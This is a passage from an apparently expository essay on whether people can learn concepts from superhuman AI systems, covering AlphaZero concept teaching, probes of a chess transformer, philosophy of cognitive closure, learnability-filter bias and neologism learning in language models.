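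The cognitive window offers a reason for each result. The idea of a pair saves people some calculation when they look for a two-move win, but none when they look for a one-move win, where they only have to see the winning square. The three-move rule, written out in full, has seven clauses. With the study's four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions per clause, each additional clause multiplies the number of possible programs by $4 \times 2^3 = 32$. Ai and colleagues estimated from people's written answers that the online participants could handle about two clauses and a small group of students about four. Two clauses give about 1,000 possible programs, four give about 1 million, and seven give about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues suggest that people learned only part of the three-move rule, and that this partial rule misled them.

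This fits the theory but is not an independent test of it, because the limits came from written answers in the same experiment. The evidence is also stronger for the harmful effect than for the helpful one. A cautious significance threshold for comparing three kinds of position would be $0.05 / 3 \approx 0.017$, and only the result for three-move wins meets it.

The harmful result shows that a correct and faithful explanation can leave people worse off. MIPlain's rules described a winning strategy and were also the program's own rules. Anyone who judged the three-move explanation by the learnability criterion would have rejected an accurate explanation.

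We can't use the formula to find the window for a grandmaster, because AlphaZero's concept vectors have no clauses to count, and something a beginner has to work through in several steps may be one familiar pattern to an expert. Ai and colleagues say that it is still an open question how to test whether something is impossible to explain, and that finding something that is would imply a limit to scientific explanation.

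### A queen move that looked too risky

In one of the chess puzzles, AlphaZero moves its queen to the corner with 31.Qa1. According to Schut and colleagues, the move is meant to make the queen more active, which is an ordinary aim. But with queens still on the board, Black can start an attack by advancing a pawn to f4. AlphaZero's line continues 31...f4 32.exf4 gxf4 33.Ne6, offering a knight. If Black takes it, White plays 34.Bh3 and captures a knight in return on the next move.

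The grandmaster had chosen a different move. After seeing AlphaZero's line, they said they would be really worried about keeping the queens on and that the idea with the knight was hard to spot. They appear to have understood what the queen move was for, but they were not confident that Black's attack would fail. AlphaZero could check this by calculating.

The grandmaster may have been right to avoid the move. Suppose that, on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, 31.Qa1 is worth 0.3 to a player who handles every complication correctly, and a safer move is worth 0.1. A player who would go wrong and lose one time in five can expect $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.04$ from 31.Qa1, which is less than the safer move offers. A lesson that persuaded this player to follow AlphaZero would make their results worse, even if the move was right for AlphaZero.

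Researchers could help players with calculation to test whether they lack a concept or just can't see far enough ahead. They could tell a grandmaster that the attack with f4 fails, or provide a chess engine that checks lines but does not suggest moves. If the grandmaster then chose 31.Qa1, calculation was probably the obstacle. If the grandmaster still saw no reason to play it, a missing idea was more likely.

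Schut and colleagues say that "computational capacity cannot be transferred", but they think it may lead AlphaZero to new ideas that people can learn. The knight move to e6 could be one. A player might never find it by calculation but might look for it in similar positions after seeing it once. The player would then be using the idea without the computing power AlphaZero needed to discover it.

### Human concepts in later layers

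If a network's own concepts were increasingly unlike ours, lessons based on them might fail even when players had plenty of time and help with calculation. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of such a divergence in a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers, which plays at about 2750 Elo, the level of a strong grandmaster, without search. The researchers trained probes to detect six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, in layers 2, 5, 10 and 15.

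In the early layers, the best type of probe identified well-defined concepts correctly about 80 to 85 percent of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 percent, so some probes did little better than guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become increasingly "alien" as they become more useful for choosing moves.

The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a version of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. Experts labelled 240 positions from Chess960 games with the same six concepts. The accuracy of a concept vector for knight outposts, trained on ordinary chess, fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent on Chess960. The researchers take this drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns, though the vector may have been too closely fitted to ordinary chess.

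The probes detected human concepts less accurately in later layers, but other concepts had not necessarily replaced them. The network may use the information about outposts early on and then discard it, keeping only what it needs to rate a move. The information might also remain in a form that the probes could not read. Lomasov and colleagues used only probes, and the network they studied is not superhuman, so their results are at best indirect evidence about superhuman concepts.

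AlphaZero does not show the same pattern, and its late layers evidently still contain a good deal that corresponds to human chess ideas. Schut and colleagues looked for vectors for human themes from the Strategic Test Suite, which was also the source of Lomasov and colleagues' ordinary chess positions. On unseen examples, the vectors satisfied the required inequalities 92 percent of the time in layer 19 and 90 percent in layer 23, both near the end of the network. The two studies used different networks, and their methods differed in detail, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

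### Closed minds and untranslatable concepts

A vector might affect AlphaZero's moves even though people fail to learn its concept under every condition anyone tries. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to call a concept permanently beyond human understanding.

Colin McGinn thinks we should expect there to be concepts that people cannot learn. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, and people can grasp some things that monkeys cannot. McGinn sees no reason to think that people can grasp everything. He also holds that a property can be real even if we are closed to it. His example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We know about consciousness through introspection and about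 the brain through our senses, and he argues that neither can give us a concept that connects the two.

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) questions whether we can make sense of wholly alien concepts. Davidson associates having a conceptual scheme with having a language. A completely different scheme would then be a language whose sentences were largely true but impossible to translate into ours. He argues that we do not understand truth in a language independently of translation. If we could translate nothing a creature said, we would also have no good reason to believe it was speaking a language.

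Davidson accepts that translation can partly fail. But to understand speakers at all, we have to assume they agree with us about a great deal. When a disagreement remains, we may be unable to tell whether they have a different concept or the same concept and different beliefs.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could talk about many things but never understand general relativity. If nobody else existed, relativity would still be true, and they would be wrong to conclude that no truths were beyond them. Nagel thinks we may be in the same position relative to some more capable mind.

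Davidson's argument is a stronger objection to the idea that AlphaZero is wholly alien than to the idea that it has a few concepts people cannot learn. AlphaZero plays by our rules, and its network contains many concepts we recognise, so we have plenty of common ground with it. Its wins are also evidence of skill that doesn't depend on translating anything. But his argument does raise the question of why we should call a direction in the network a *concept* if nobody can say what the direction means. A causal test can provide part of the answer. If changing the direction affects AlphaZero's moves consistently across many new positions, the direction functions much as a concept would.

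Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn that monkeys cannot understand our questions, let alone the answers, whereas we do understand the questions that McGinn says we cannot answer. The chess ending with two bishops suggests that people can understand a question and still be unable to understand its answer. Anyone who knows the rules can ask why a position takes 66 moves to win, but the only complete answer may be a tree of variations too large for anyone to take in.

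That is a limit of size, whereas McGinn meant a limit of kind, which more paper and time would not overcome, just as they would not help a monkey. Limits of size seem more likely in chess, because every claim about who is winning depends on moves that a person can follow one at a time. A person might be able to check any part of the reason for a move without ever understanding the whole.

### What a learnability filter leaves out

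If researchers keep only the explanations people can learn from, they will discard correct explanations as well as false ones. The remaining concepts may then give a misleading picture of the program, even if all are genuine.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program uses 100 concepts, of which 30 are close to human ideas and 70 are not. People learn 60 percent of the close ones and 10 percent of the others, which makes 18 close concepts and 7 others. Researchers who looked only at these 25 would conclude that 72 percent of the program's concepts were close to human ideas, when the true figure was 30 percent.

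Something similar could have happened in the chess study. Schut and colleagues tried to teach the grandmasters only concepts that a machine student had already learned. Most of the vectors the researchers rejected by this test may have represented nothing, but nobody knows how many represented concepts that AlphaZero uses. Schut and colleagues say in the preprint's abstract that AlphaZero's new knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The results could support this for some of the concepts that passed the filters, but not for AlphaZero's knowledge as a whole. The researchers are more cautious in the appendix, where they allow that some concepts may be intrinsically hard for people to learn.

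This selection matters little to players who want new ideas, since they could not have used the rejected concepts anyway. It matters more for predicting what the program will do, because the moves that people find most surprising may depend most on concepts the filter removed.

Researchers could distort the picture further if they revised an explanation repeatedly until people's scores improved. The easiest way to make it more learnable might be to bring it closer to what people already believe about chess. The researchers would not notice if the explanation had become less accurate unless they also checked each version against the network.

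Researchers could reduce the problem by running the causal tests before the lessons and reporting how many vectors passed the tests but could not be taught. They could also ablate all the learnable concepts at once and measure how much weaker the program became. If it still easily beat the best human players, much of its advantage would probably come from something the lessons had missed, though the network might also have compensated for the ablated concepts.

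### Partial lessons and new words

People may be able to learn part of a concept that is too large to learn in full. Ai and colleagues propose splitting a complex strategy into short explanations of its sub-goals, each simple enough to use, and teaching them in order of difficulty. Ai, Langer and colleagues cite earlier work in which a sequence of explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, a method of putting a list in order. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters for a related reason, citing the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that a learner can do some things with help that they cannot yet do alone. That range moves as people learn, so a concept out of reach today may be teachable after several easier ones.

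A simplified version can also be valuable in its own right. Engineers use Newton's mechanics to build bridges, although relativity is more accurate, because the difference is negligible at ordinary speeds. They also know where Newton's mechanics fails. To learn where a simplified superhuman concept fails, researchers would have to compare it with the program on many positions. If it agreed with AlphaZero in 90 percent of them, it might be an excellent guide for players, but it would be a rival concept, and people who learned it would mispredict the program in the other 10 percent.

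Other concepts may be difficult mainly because we have no words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people need new words both for human concepts they want machines to learn and for machine concepts they want to understand. A useful new word should be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to be informative. To show that the idea could work, they added words to a language model's vocabulary and trained the model to associate them with properties of its answers, such as length and variety. The training changed only the numbers that represented the new words.

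In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues extended the method to concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers. They also asked the model to describe what its new words meant. To check a description, they gave it to the model in place of the new word and measured whether it had a similar effect on the answers. They sometimes found "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that people would consider unrelated to the concept but that affected the model much as the new word did. A description can therefore have the intended effect on the model's answers without helping a person understand the concept.

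In these experiments, the machine learned the words, and people already had many of the concepts. The results show that people can use a new word to refer to something in a model and ask for more or less of it, but not that a word enables people to learn a concept they could not learn before.

AlphaZero cannot describe its concepts in words, but researchers could name them. Even an invented label on each puzzle would have shown the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept. Researchers could teach the same puzzles to three groups of players, one without labels, one with a label for each concept and one with the labels assigned at random. If only the players with the correct labels improved, the concepts were learnable, and part of the difficulty was knowing which puzzles to compare.
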